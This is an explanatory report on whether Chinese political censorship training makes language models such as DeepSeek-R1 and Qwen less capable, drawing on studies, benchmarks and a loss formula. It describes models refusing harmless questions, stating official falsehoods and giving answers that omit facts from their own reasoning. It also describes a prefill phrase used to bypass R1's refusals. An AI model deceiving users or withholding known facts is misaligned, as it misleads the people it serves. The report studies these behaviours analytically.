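# Does political conformity training make Chinese language models less capable?

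## How Chinese language models are trained to follow the party line

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Several of the most widely used models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (whose models are called Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). These companies publish the weights (the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves) of many of their models, so anyone with enough hardware can download a model and run it privately.

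Chinese regulations require companies that offer language models to the public to keep answers on political subjects within official limits. One way to comply is political conformity training, which makes a model refuse, deflect or give the official Chinese position when a user asks about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown or the status of Taiwan. The effect on political answers is much easier to see than any harm to the model's mathematics, coding or general knowledge, which depends a good deal on how and where the developer applies the training.

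### From raw text to a finished model

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions of the next word across trillions of words from the web, books and computer code. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage. The pretrained model can continue a text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

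Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant, usually by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers that the developer has paired with example prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from human judges, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. Developers use both methods to teach skills as well as conduct, such as declining to help build a weapon. Political conformity training can use the same methods with different example answers or different scoring.

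Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, text in which the model works through a problem before giving its final answer. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions makes these traces longer and more useful, and much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding depends on them. The evidence below indicates that DeepSeek's political training stops the model from writing a trace on political questions. If the model also stopped writing traces in other subjects, it would probably become less capable in them.

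### What the rules require

The central legal text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, the political scientists Pan and Xu quote Article 4, which requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". The article prohibits content that incites subversion or the overturn of the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. These categories are broad. "Harming the nation's image" could cover most criticism of the government, and a cautious company will presumably read it that way.

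Article 17 requires a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, enforces this rule and can punish violations under the country's cybersecurity and data laws.

The pass marks come from the technical standard TC260-003, released in February 2024, and its successor GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since November 2025. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak Asian studies institute CEIAS, describes the requirements. A provider submits 2,000 test questions covering the official risk categories, including violations of core socialist values. The model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, either by refusing or by answering within approved boundaries. It may wrongly refuse no more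 than 5% of the harmless questions. The provider must also keep a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries. These lists are secret, but CEIAS expects them to include the names of top leaders and terms such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Tibet. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed the registration.

The 5% limit probably discourages blanket refusal to some extent. But the companies most likely write the harmless questions themselves, as CEIAS points out, and they have little reason to choose ones close to a forbidden subject. A model could therefore pass while still refusing innocent questions about the geography of Tibet, for example.

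### Data, training and filters

The Measures require providers to ensure that training data is lawful and to prevent illegal content by screening and retraining models. These duties correspond to three places where providers can apply political control: the pretraining data, post-training, and the filters around a hosted service.

Censorship affects the training data long before AI companies collect it. Decades of censorship have reduced what the Chinese web contains about protests and dissidents, and state media fill some of the space. The project page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* reports that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a large public collection of web text, closely match state-coordinated articles. That is about 3.1 million documents. The share is 24% among documents that mention Communist Party plenums. Developers can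 restrict the data further. Pan and Xu quote a report by the regulator saying that, after a regulatory campaign in 2025, the company Baichuan dropped questionable sources and adopted strict standards for collecting web text.

Filters sit between the user and the model, check the question or the answer, and block or replace what they catch. In the same 2025 campaign, the company 360 and another firm improved the software that recognises politically sensitive content so that it blocked more accurately. An outsider can sometimes detect a filter by asking the same model the same question in two places. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* compared models on China-facing platforms with the versions on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models. Alibaba's and Baichuan's models gave different answers in the two places, while DeepSeek's followed the party line in both.

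The rest of this report considers only post-training. A filter can spoil an answer, but it does not change the model's abilities, and it is not included when someone downloads the weights. Censored pretraining data could well affect what a model knows, but no one outside the companies can compare a Chinese model with an otherwise identical one pretrained on uncensored text. Developers outside China also train on the Chinese web, so the problem is not unique to Chinese models. Post-training changes the same weights that a model uses for mathematics and coding, and outsiders can train open-weight models further or try to undo the original post-training.

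### Locating the control in the weights

Pan and Xu, whose study appeared in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, put 145 questions on Chinese politics to nine models, four Chinese and five American. They took the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had singled out for blocking. They asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, and ChatGLM, an early Zhipu model, 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

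The study found inaccurate answers as well as refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models whose accuracy it measured. Two other Chinese models, Baichuan and ChatGLM, were within the American range at about 8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist with a background in nuclear weapons.

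A general lack of knowledge does not seem to explain the gap between the Chinese and American models. The gap shrank a great deal on the 30 least sensitive of the 145 questions, where a model that merely lacked knowledge would also have done badly. The language of the training text does not seem to explain much either. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but for any one model that difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If censored Chinese text were the main cause, the Chinese models should have refused few questions in English.

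Language can matter more than this, depending on what researchers count. In April 2026 CEIAS asked four newer Chinese models about the politics of 37 countries and territories, and counted answers in which Chinese official content displaced the subject of the question. On the ten worst topics, the rate was 24% in English and 59% in Mandarin, although Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 stayed at roughly 14% in both. CEIAS tested different models with different questions, and counted a different failure from the refusals in *PNAS Nexus*, so both results can be right.

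Pan and Xu say that their study is observational and does not prove that regulation causes the refusals. The version of ChatGLM they tested predated the Measures and refused least, which is consistent with regulation being the cause, but ChatGLM also came out of a university, which might explain its low refusal rate. They also reached the models through programming interfaces to hosted services, so a filter on the server, rather than training, could have produced some of the refusals.

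Ruling that out requires examining the released weights. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, did so for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025. They gathered questions from Reddit, Twitter and a language model, removed any that American models flagged as harmful, and kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. Because that set contains only censored questions, they wrote a new one to measure how often R1 censors, with 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and did not select these by R1's response. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the topics, and more than 90% of the questions on 86 of them. On the least censored topic, the Great Leap Forward, it censored two thirds.

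In 97.3% of the 10,030 censored cases, R1 gave a stock reply stating the official position, with an empty reasoning trace. When asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it declared that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. In the remaining 2.7%, it simply refused to answer, again with no reasoning.

The training leaves R1's underlying knowledge in place. Naseh and colleagues started R1's reasoning trace with the words "Okay, the user is asking", and repeated the phrase if R1 still skipped its reasoning. R1 then reasoned and answered 97.86% of the questions it had previously censored. They also had R1 summarise and translate texts on the same forbidden subjects, including 1,965 articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and found no sign of censorship. So the training seems to make R1 censor its answers to direct questions without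 affecting how it summarises or translates texts on the same subjects. Such a narrow change gives less reason to fear for the model's mathematics than a broad change in its behaviour would, but narrow training can have wide effects, so only measurement can settle the question.

There is also fairly good evidence that R1's censorship comes from post-training. DeepSeek built R1 on the same pretrained network as its general-purpose model V3, but V3 gave a template answer or a refusal on only 13.4% of the 10,030 prompts. Their shared pretraining cannot explain this difference. Some of the gap is an artefact, because the prompts were chosen based on R1's responses, but the artefact is probably small, since R1 also censored nearly everything in the unselected set.

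### How much the models differ

R1 is an extreme case. Naseh and colleagues ran the same 10,030 prompts through QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and counted 13 clear refusals, most of them about Tiananmen. The comparison makes QwQ look somewhat less censored than it is. The prompts were chosen because R1 censors them, so any other model would look freer, and the count leaves out answers that reason at length and arrive at the official view. Even so, 13 refusals is very few for a model from a company under the same law.

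The version of QwQ on Alibaba's website was much stricter than the downloaded one, so Alibaba apparently relied mostly on the website's filter for this model, while DeepSeek built the censorship into R1 itself. DeepSeek also made six smaller models from R1 by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. These models gained much of R1's ability in mathematics and coding but hardly any of its censorship, and none of them censored more than 0.3% of the prompts.

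On 28 September 2026 the German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark of 967 hand-picked questions on subjects sensitive in China. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech report on the results, six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41% of the questions. The rest of the time they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers to 70% of the questions and the French model Mistral Small to 92%. An automatic grader decided what counted as balanced. Aleph Alpha also has a commercial interest in a wide gap, because it sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies in competition with Chinese models.

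A second test suggests a similar form of control. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, an October report for Vals AI, an American company that evaluates models, Ozerov (2026) tested models on hundreds of free-response questions in several languages. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused and frequently endorsed the official position instead, though not always. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash said yes and listed the evidence. The models also followed the official line less closely when Ozerov told them they were working for a company in the United States, or ran them inside the software that coding agents use.

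This makes it harder to tell whether conformity training makes models less capable. Most of the detailed evidence concerns R1, which was trained to stop reasoning and recite official answers. A model that reasons its way to an official answer has learned something different, so results for one may not hold for the other.

Aleph Alpha's benchmark also offers weak evidence that a small amount of post-training data can give a model political habits. Nemotron Cascade 2, from the American chipmaker Nvidia, followed the party line in 17% of its answers. Aleph Alpha attributes this to the model's post-training data, but that explanation has not been proven. According to Jarvis AI, about 3,500 of the 9.3 million records in that data came from DeepSeek and Qwen models. If Aleph Alpha is right, fewer than one record in 2,000 was enough to shift the model's political answers, and so few records would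 leave the rest of the training almost unchanged.

### Capability cost

The capability cost of political training is the difference between a model's score on a non-political task and the score the same model would have had without the political training. Call the released model $M_1$, and call $M_0$ the model that the same company would have produced from the same data, computing power and methods with the political part left out. If $S$ is the score on some test, the cost is

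$$C = S(M_0) - S(M_1).$$

A positive $C$ means that the training did harm. The test has to be non-political because the training is meant to distort political answers, so a false statement about Liu Xiaobo does not count towards $C$, however bad it is for the user. A wrong answer in algebra or insecure code would count if the political training caused it. Either would be spillover, a change in behaviour on subjects or tasks that the training did not target.

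No company has released $M_0$, and it probably does not exist. Every attempt to estimate $C$ therefore uses a substitute for it, and there are three candidates.

The easiest is to compare a Chinese model with a foreign one. Let $F$ be the foreign model. Then

$$S(F) - S(M_1) = [S(F) - S(M_0)] + C.$$

The bracket contains every other reason why the two models might differ, such as the quantity and quality of the data, the number of chips, the skill of the engineers and the release date. It may not be small or even positive. A Chinese model may therefore trail an American one by five points even if political conformity training did it no harm, or match it because other advantages made up for the harm.

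Comparing Chinese models with each other does not isolate the effect of censorship either. Naseh and colleagues describe QwQ-32B and R1 as comparable in performance, although QwQ has 32 billion weights and R1 has 671 billion. Of the two, QwQ is the one that hardly ever refuses. But R1 uses only about 37 billion of its weights for any given word, QwQ came out later, and the two companies used different data and training recipes. Any of these differences could explain the comparable performance, even if censorship did not weaken R1.

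A better approach is to add political training to a model and test it before and after, ideally alongside a copy that gets the same additional training without the political examples. Everything else then stays fixed, so any difference in scores comes from those examples, random variation, or both. Naseh and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. Such experiments only approximate real training, because researchers have to guess what DeepSeek or Alibaba did and usually work with smaller models and far fewer examples.

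The remaining option is to start from the released model, train the political behaviour out of it, and see whether the scores rise. The American search company Perplexity did this to R1 and called the result R1-1776. It is the best-known decensored variant (a copy of an open-weight model that a third party has altered so that it answers political questions). This method tests the developer's real political training at full scale. But removing the behaviour takes further training, which can itself raise or lower scores and may not repair any damage the original training did. If the scores stay the same, the original training may still have made the model less capable.

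## Three views of what the training costs

No one has released $M_0$, so people have had to base their arguments about lost capability on what they know about censorship, training methods, or a few test scores. Some expect political conformity training to weaken a model at everything. Others, including a Chinese company that adds such training and an American company that removes it, say the loss is too small to measure. A third group accepts the good scores in mathematics and coding but expects damage in work that the usual tests don't cover.

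### A general loss

Stephen Roach, a former chairman of Morgan Stanley Asia who teaches at Yale, set out an early version of this view in 2023 in *How censorship in China could hold back its quest for AI supremacy*, an essay for the South China Morning Post. He argued that a language model depends on the knowledge in its training text, and that Chinese censorship reduces that knowledge. He cited the campaign group Freedom House, which gave China 2 points out of 35 for freedom of online content, against an average of 20 across the 70 countries in its survey. Roach concluded that "state censorship encumbers China with small language models" and predicted that chatbots would produce less the harder the regulator tried to control them.

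Wenhao Ma recalls in ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) that when Baidu launched Ernie Bot, China tech watchers called censorship an obstacle "almost guaranteed to hinder its capability". Three years later, Ma thinks DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have built competitive models despite censorship.

The strong form of the prediction has failed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, reports that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, and OpenAI's o1 79.2%. DeepSeek also trained the underlying network on a lot of English text, so the limited content of the Chinese web matters less than Roach supposed. But conformity training could still have lowered R1's score by a few points, because other advantages could have hidden the loss.

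Roach's argument is mainly about pretraining text. Someone who thinks post-training does general harm needs a different explanation of how training a model's answers about Taiwan could lead to mistakes in algebra. Four explanations are plausible, but some have much more evidence than others.

The simplest is overwriting. A model has no separate store of weights for politics, so training on political examples changes numbers that other skills also use. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights, $E_p$ for the model's error on the political examples, and $E_s$ for its error on some other skill, such as algebra. The gradient $\nabla E$ is the direction in which an error rises fastest. A training step of small size $\eta$ on the political examples moves the weights against the gradient of $E_p$:

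$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla E_p.$$

To a first approximation, the error on algebra then changes by

$$\Delta E_s \approx -\eta \, \nabla E_s \cdot \nabla E_p.$$

If the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the model gets worse at algebra. If they are at right angles, its algebra stays the same, and if they point the same way, it improves. The gradients aren't guaranteed to be at right angles, and small conflicts can add up over thousands of steps.

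During training, R1 tended to mix languages in its reasoning traces, so DeepSeek rewarded it for keeping to one. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this slightly lowered performance, but that DeepSeek kept the reward because people found the traces easier to read. This non-political example probably overstates how much political training would lower performance, because the language reward acted on every trace the model wrote, whereas political training acts on a small fraction of prompts.

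Conformity training could also do general harm by disrupting the model's reasoning. R1's template answers come with an empty reasoning trace, and Lingua Sinica, a publication about Chinese media, describes a model that "stopped thinking altogether" once a conversation turned to the activist Ai Weiwei. Rewarding such answers teaches the model to skip its reasoning under certain conditions, and the damage depends on which conditions it learns. Skipping it for questions about Taiwan would not affect algebra, but a looser rule, such as skipping it for questions about history or law, could do a lot of harm.

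DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor of R1, by reinforcement learning alone. During that training, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and its reasoning traces grew much longer. Not all of the gain came from length, but a model that lost the habit of reasoning would presumably lose much of that gain. R1 kept the habit in mathematics, so any harm from this mechanism is most likely to appear on questions of fact and judgement that resemble political ones.

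The third candidate concerns honesty. Pretraining leaves the facts about Tiananmen in the weights, and political training then rewards answers that contradict them. A model could adapt by learning a list of exceptions, or by becoming slightly less likely, on every subject, to state what the evidence in its weights supports. Elon Musk has made a similar general claim, though not about China. According to Particle.news' *Musk Says AI Must Pursue Truth, Beauty and Curiosity to Stay Safe*, he told a podcast that forcing models to accept falsehoods destabilises their reasoning and can make an AI "go insane". No measurement backs his claim, but experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which narrow training on bad answers changed a model's behaviour broadly, give the idea some support.

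Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara compared DeepSeek's reasoning on sensitive prompts with its final answers in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025). They found facts in the reasoning that the answers left out or reworded, so R1's answer on a sensitive subject sometimes doesn't follow from its reasoning. The same gap would be worrying in medicine or engineering. Training works against it in mathematics and coding, where DeepSeek rewarded R1 for final answers that an automatic check found correct, but most questions in history, law and policy can't be checked this way.

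The last candidate is that refusal spreads to harmless questions, and here the evidence comes from DeepSeek itself. Chinese SimpleQA is a quiz of short factual questions in Chinese. R1 answered 63.7% of them correctly, and the older V3, built on the same pretrained network, answered 68.0%. On the English SimpleQA the newer model did better than the old one, by 30.1% to 24.9%. DeepSeek attributes the drop in Chinese mainly to R1's refusal of certain questions after "safety RL", the part of its reinforcement learning that rewarded safe answers, and puts the score without that training at over 70%. The implied loss is therefore

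$$S(M_0) - S(M_1) > 70 - 63.7 = 6.3 \text{ points}.$$

This is unusually close to an estimate of $C$ for a developer to publish, but it is not quite one. DeepSeek does not list the subjects that R1 refused, and "safety" covers weapons and crime as well as politics. Politics is a plausible cause, since the score fell in Chinese and rose in English, but any refusals of questions that were themselves political do not count towards the loss of capability. The missing points also reflect facts that R1 declined to state rather than facts it had lost.

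How far refusal and deflection spread seems to depend on the subject. When CEIAS asked Qwen about the national cuisine of Taiwan, the reply first declared the island an inalienable part of China, then praised its food as a component of Chinese cuisine. Official content dominated 81% of the study's 160 answers about Taiwan, on topics from food to foreign policy. Yet the same models answered clearly when asked about the cuisine or geography of any of the other 36 countries.

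### No measurable loss

Two companies on opposite political sides have claimed that this kind of training barely affects ability. Huawei and Zhejiang University trained R1 further to avoid politically sensitive content, toxic speech and incitement to crime. Huawei put the resulting loss of performance at less than 1%, according to Reuters. Perplexity released a decensored version of R1 and wrote on the accompanying page, *R1 1776*, that removing the censorship "had no impact on its core reasoning capabilities".

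Although Huawei and Perplexity disagree about censorship, both say their models were undamaged. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each company had a commercial reason to say so about its own model. They also tested different changes, since Huawei added restrictions to a model that already had plenty, while Perplexity removed them. Still, there are good reasons, which don't depend on trusting either company, to expect small effects.

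One factor is the quantity of data. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, of which 600,000 were reasoning problems and the rest covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. The company has not said how many were political. If there were 8,000, they would make up 1% of the total. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general prompts only in the final 400.

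The safety data as a whole was not negligible, though. DeepSeek used 106,000 prompts with labelled answers to train the model that scored R1's safety, compared with 66,000 pairs of answers for the one that scored helpfulness. The number of examples is also a poor guide to their effect, because a few can change a model's political answers a lot, as Nvidia's Nemotron may illustrate.

Developers can also protect other skills by training on them at the same time. Suppose that a share $w$ of each training step goes to political examples and the remaining $1-w$ to algebra. The change in the algebra error becomes

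$$\Delta E_s \approx -\eta \left[ w \, \nabla E_s \cdot \nabla E_p + (1-w) \, \lVert \nabla E_s \rVert^2 \right].$$

The second term in the brackets is never negative, so it can only reduce the error. With $w$ at 1%, the political examples do net harm only if each one raises the algebra error more than 99 times as much as each algebra example lowers it. That can happen when the model has already learned algebra well, because $\nabla E_s$ is then close to zero and neither kind of example changes the error much. But once the model starts to get worse at algebra, the gradient grows and the algebra examples begin to bring the error back down.

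R1's final training stage mixed rewards for correct mathematics, code and logic with rewards for helpful and safe answers. The reinforcement learning method also penalized the model when its outputs drifted from those of a reference copy. DeepSeek set this penalty low, with a coefficient of 0.001, and in the earlier stages it replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty discouraged sudden changes more than gradual ones. The mixed rewards probably did more to protect the model's skills. However, they protect only the skills they cover, so they don't protect the security of the model's code if the developer never scores it.

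The most interesting argument that the training barely reduces capability is that the political behaviour may be separable. On this account, some part of the network detects a forbidden subject and triggers the official answer. Otherwise, the model computes what it would have computed without the political training. In the terms used above, the political gradient lies almost at right angles to everything else. R1 fits this account because it answered nearly all the censored questions once researchers had started its reasoning for it, and it translated forbidden texts freely.

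Work on Qwen3 points to the same conclusion. According to CEIAS, the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, got the model to write out the guidelines it was following. For questions about China, these included "Keep the answer positive and constructive". For questions about the United States, Kenya or Belgium, they called for neutrality and objectivity. In *Why the Chinese Government Taught AI to Lie*, the engineer Pete Warden, a critic of the censorship, admits to not having expected that developers could build "effective censorship" into models whose training data contained so many of the inconvenient facts. Warden does not address whether the censorship makes models less capable, but a model that keeps the facts and withholds them is what separability would predict.

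Distillation offers another kind of evidence. The American firm CTGT trained a smaller model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and tested both on 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a question about China with a similar one that did not mention it. As Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, on the news site Semafor, the DeepSeek model's answer was that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the smaller model's answer was that the evidence showed there were camps. In general, the censorship did not carry over to the smaller model. DeepSeek's own distilled models had behaved in much the same way a year earlier.

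This shows that a smaller model can learn a larger one's abilities without its censorship, but it is weak evidence about whether the two are connected inside the larger model. CTGT designed its model for financial work such as options pricing. If most of the training outputs were about such work, they contained hardly any censorship for the smaller model to copy, however closely censorship and ability may be connected in DeepSeek's weights. CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship disappeared. The firm also sells distilled models, although it says that those it ships do not derive from Chinese models.

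Attempts to retrain the original models have been less successful. Lingua Sinica recounts earlier China Media Project research on governments outside China that had DeepSeek's model retrained for their own use. The retrained models could still give problematic answers on China's obvious red lines, such as Taiwan. This is weak evidence against the idea that a clean switch controls conformity, because some of the official line may come from pretraining data, which no switch controls, and the retraining was not always meant to make the model speak freely. One Indian version refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Modi, and China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* documents cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates in which local adaptations censored human rights content or promoted restricted definitions of rights.

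People sometimes defend Chinese AI with a different but similar-sounding argument about where the rules apply. In *Risk of censorship to China’s AI leadership ambitions is overblown*, also for the South China Morning Post, Marianne Lu, then a student at Stanford, wrote that censorship "constrains only one application of LLMs: public-facing chatbots". Lu's example was a Huawei model that monitors mines for faults and has no political output to control. But if a company builds its mining software on a general model that has already had political training, the software inherits any effect of that training on the weights. Even if Lu is right about the economics, that may have no bearing on the size of $C$.

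### A loss that benchmarks miss

A model could also keep its full ability on ordinary tasks and lose some of it when politics comes up in passing. Suppose a user asks for a payroll program for an office in Tibet. The task is not political, but the prompt contains a word that political training has taught the model to treat with care. If $q$ is the share of test prompts with such a feature, the average capability cost is

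$$C = (1-q)\,C_{\text{far}} + q\,C_{\text{near}},$$

where $C_{\text{near}}$ is the cost on prompts that touch politics and $C_{\text{far}}$ is the cost on all the others. A mathematics benchmark has a $q$ of about zero. It would therefore report no loss whenever $C_{\text{far}}$ is zero, even if $C_{\text{near}}$ were 20 points. If one prompt in a hundred touched politics, those 20 points would lower the average by only 0.2, which anyone would dismiss as noise. It would still matter a great deal to the office in Tibet.

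People who hold this view accept the benchmark scores. CEIAS writes that Chinese models "perform well on technical benchmarks" but often fail on sensitive questions, even when China is not mentioned. It asked 40 questions about each country and found that the use of official rhetoric depended much more on the topic than on the country. When asked how Australia views the current international order, Kimi gave one sentence on Australia and then moved on to the leadership of the Communist Party of China. Kimi gave this kind of answer to about a third of the questions on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek to about a quarter.

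A question about the international order is still political, so these failures do not add to $C$. But they show that training meant for Chinese politics affects answers about Australia and Estonia, which makes an effect on something non-political more plausible. CEIAS also cites a 2025 study that comes closer to showing such an effect, because it found party slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism. Tests by the security firm CrowdStrike also come closer, because R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned a politically sensitive subject.

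A benchmark can also miss a loss because it doesn't measure the quality that got worse, such as code security. Most coding tests run a program and check whether its output is right, so a program can pass even if it leaves its users' passwords where anyone can read them. Reinforcement learning, at least for R1, uses the same check to reward the model, so a developer who damaged a model's coding ability would tend to repair the part that the test measures. Any lasting harm would be in qualities that neither the training nor the benchmark scores.

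ChinaTalk's 2024 test of Chinese chatbots gives some support both to this view and to the view that the loss is negligible. Nancy Yu, who wrote it, saw a "noticeable tradeoff" between control of content and a chatbot's competence at open-ended questions. But she also judged that the controls worked without "suffocating" that competence, and that the best Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship. Asked whether China has the rule of law, the version of Alibaba's model on Hugging Face gave a sensible answer. The version on the company's Chinese platform followed the official line, but its answer included the nonsense phrase "the rule of Frosty" and the stray Chinese words for "tomato trade". This suggests that heavy control can reduce the quality of an answer as well as change its politics, though it is one answer from an old model, and the two versions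 may have differed in other ways.

The best-known recent argument about the cost of censorship comes from an August 2026 article in East Asia Forum, an online journal of policy analysis, which calls that cost a "stability tax". According to IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), the article argues that generative AI draws its value from the open-ended language that the Chinese government wants to control, and that this creates an "unavoidable cost" to China's ambitions at the frontier of AI.

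"Cost" can mean several different things here. The article makes a modest claim about ability. It acknowledges that R1 beat its Western competitors in mathematics and coding, but reports that the model refused or deflected about 85% of prompts on sensitive subjects. It also cites what is evidently the study by Pan and Xu. All of this evidence concerns political questions, so it shows that the training does what the government wants but not whether anything else got worse.

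The rest of the case is about trust and markets. Large companies outside China mostly buy from American providers. Australia, Taiwan and Italy have barred DeepSeek's app from government systems, and downloads of the app have dropped sharply. But a government might ban a model because it distrusts the company or worries about where the data goes, even if the model had lost no ability. IANS also reports the article's remark that developers often choose Chinese open models because they perform comparably at a lower price, which does not suggest a large loss of ability.

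The article says that state-controlled media enters the training data of all models and makes them more favorable to governments that control their press. If so, this effect is separate from conformity training and applies to American models too. There is other evidence that American models have some political caution, whether from their data or from company policy. Fortune (2026) describes a study of ten models, nearly all from American companies, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. When asked to write political criticism, the models refused an average of 34% of the time for five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, and 14% of the time for five freer countries. The rates varied widely between models, and the figures do not show whether training data or company policy was responsible. Whatever the cause, an American model compared with a Chinese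 one cannot be assumed to be free of political influence.

Without those other effects, the stability tax is only a suspicion that a model that cannot discuss politics openly will also be worse at related tasks that need open-ended judgement. This is a version of the loss that benchmarks miss, and researchers can test for it.

### What each view predicts

The three views differ in what they expect from three kinds of experiment.

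| View | Adding political training | Removing political training | Tasks near political subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| General loss | Scores fall on mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and fall further as the political share grows | Scores rise, unless the damage is permanent | Scores fall, at least as much as elsewhere |
| No measurable loss | Scores change no more than they do between repeated runs | Scores stay the same, apart from side effects of the new training | Scores match those on similar prompts without political words |
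| A loss that benchmarks miss | Ordinary scores hold, but politically worded prompts or unscored qualities get worse | Ordinary scores hold, and the hidden losses shrink | Scores fall here and hardly anywhere else |

A controlled experiment that adds political training most directly tests whether such training causes a general loss of ability. If a model trained on political examples does as well in every subject as an otherwise identical model trained on harmless ones, the claim of general harm becomes hard to defend, at least for training of that size and kind. Removing political training gives weaker evidence, because scores would also stay the same if the damage were permanent. It therefore matters whether overwritten skills come back, and how much extra training it takes to recover them.

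The view that the training causes no measurable loss and the view that it causes a loss benchmarks miss predict the same scores on ordinary benchmarks, so more mathematics results can't settle which is right. The two views differ on whether the model reacts only to a question about Tibetan independence, or also to the word "Tibet" in a request for a payroll program. A fair test would give the same task, with and without the political word, to both the model and a copy without the political training. Without that copy, a drop in performance might come from the odd wording or from something the model learned about Tibet in pretraining.

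The views can also overlap. Refusals on a Chinese quiz could lower a model's score by several points without affecting its mathematics, which would be a real but narrow loss. A finding of "no measurable loss" also depends on the precision of the measurement, since the tests that companies usually report may not distinguish a loss of half a point from no loss at all.

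## How small a loss the benchmarks can detect

Perplexity's "no impact" and Huawei's "less than 1%" both describe test scores. Every score has some random error, and on some of the tests companies quote most often, that error is far more than one point.

### What the tests ask

Three of the usual benchmarks cover mathematics. AIME 2024 has the 30 problems from that year's competition, MATH-500 has 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty, and GSM8K has 1,319 word problems that a good primary school pupil could solve. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote to be hard for non-specialists even with a search engine.

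The other tests are broader. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. According to *KIEval* (2024), a paper on evaluation methods, the subjects range from elementary mathematics to US history and law. DROP asks questions about a passage that require the model to count, add or compare things in the text. C-Eval is a Chinese exam with 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 disciplines. Its questions span four levels, from middle school to professional qualifications (Huang, Bai and colleagues, *C-EVAL*).

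### The error in a score

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the similar questions that its authors could have asked. If a model would get a share $p$ of that larger pool right, its score on $n$ independent questions varies around $p$ with a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The score lands within one standard error of $p$ about two thirds of the time. For a model with $p = 0.8$, the standard error on a single run of AIME's 30 questions is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 30}$, or 7.3 percentage points, so scores of 73% and 87% would both be unremarkable.

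Comparing two models adds the error of the second score to that of the first. If the two scores are independent and about equally uncertain, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of either one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to turn this into the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect. With the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference, the loss must be at least

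$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \sqrt{2} \times SE \approx 4 \times SE.$$

The table applies this to the seven benchmarks, at scores typical of a strong model from 2025. The last column assumes a question-by-question comparison of two models that disagree on 5% of the questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Standard error (points) | Smallest detectable loss, independent scores | Smallest detectable loss, question by question |
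|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 80% | 7.3 | 29 | too few questions |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 70% | 3.3 | 13 | 4.5 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95% | 1.0 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 95% | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| DROP | 9,622 | 92% | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 88% | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| C-Eval | 13,948 | 90% | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The figures for DROP are too optimistic. Its 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several questions wrong at once. Miller found that accounting for this clustering tripled the standard error of the DROP scores of Anthropic's models.

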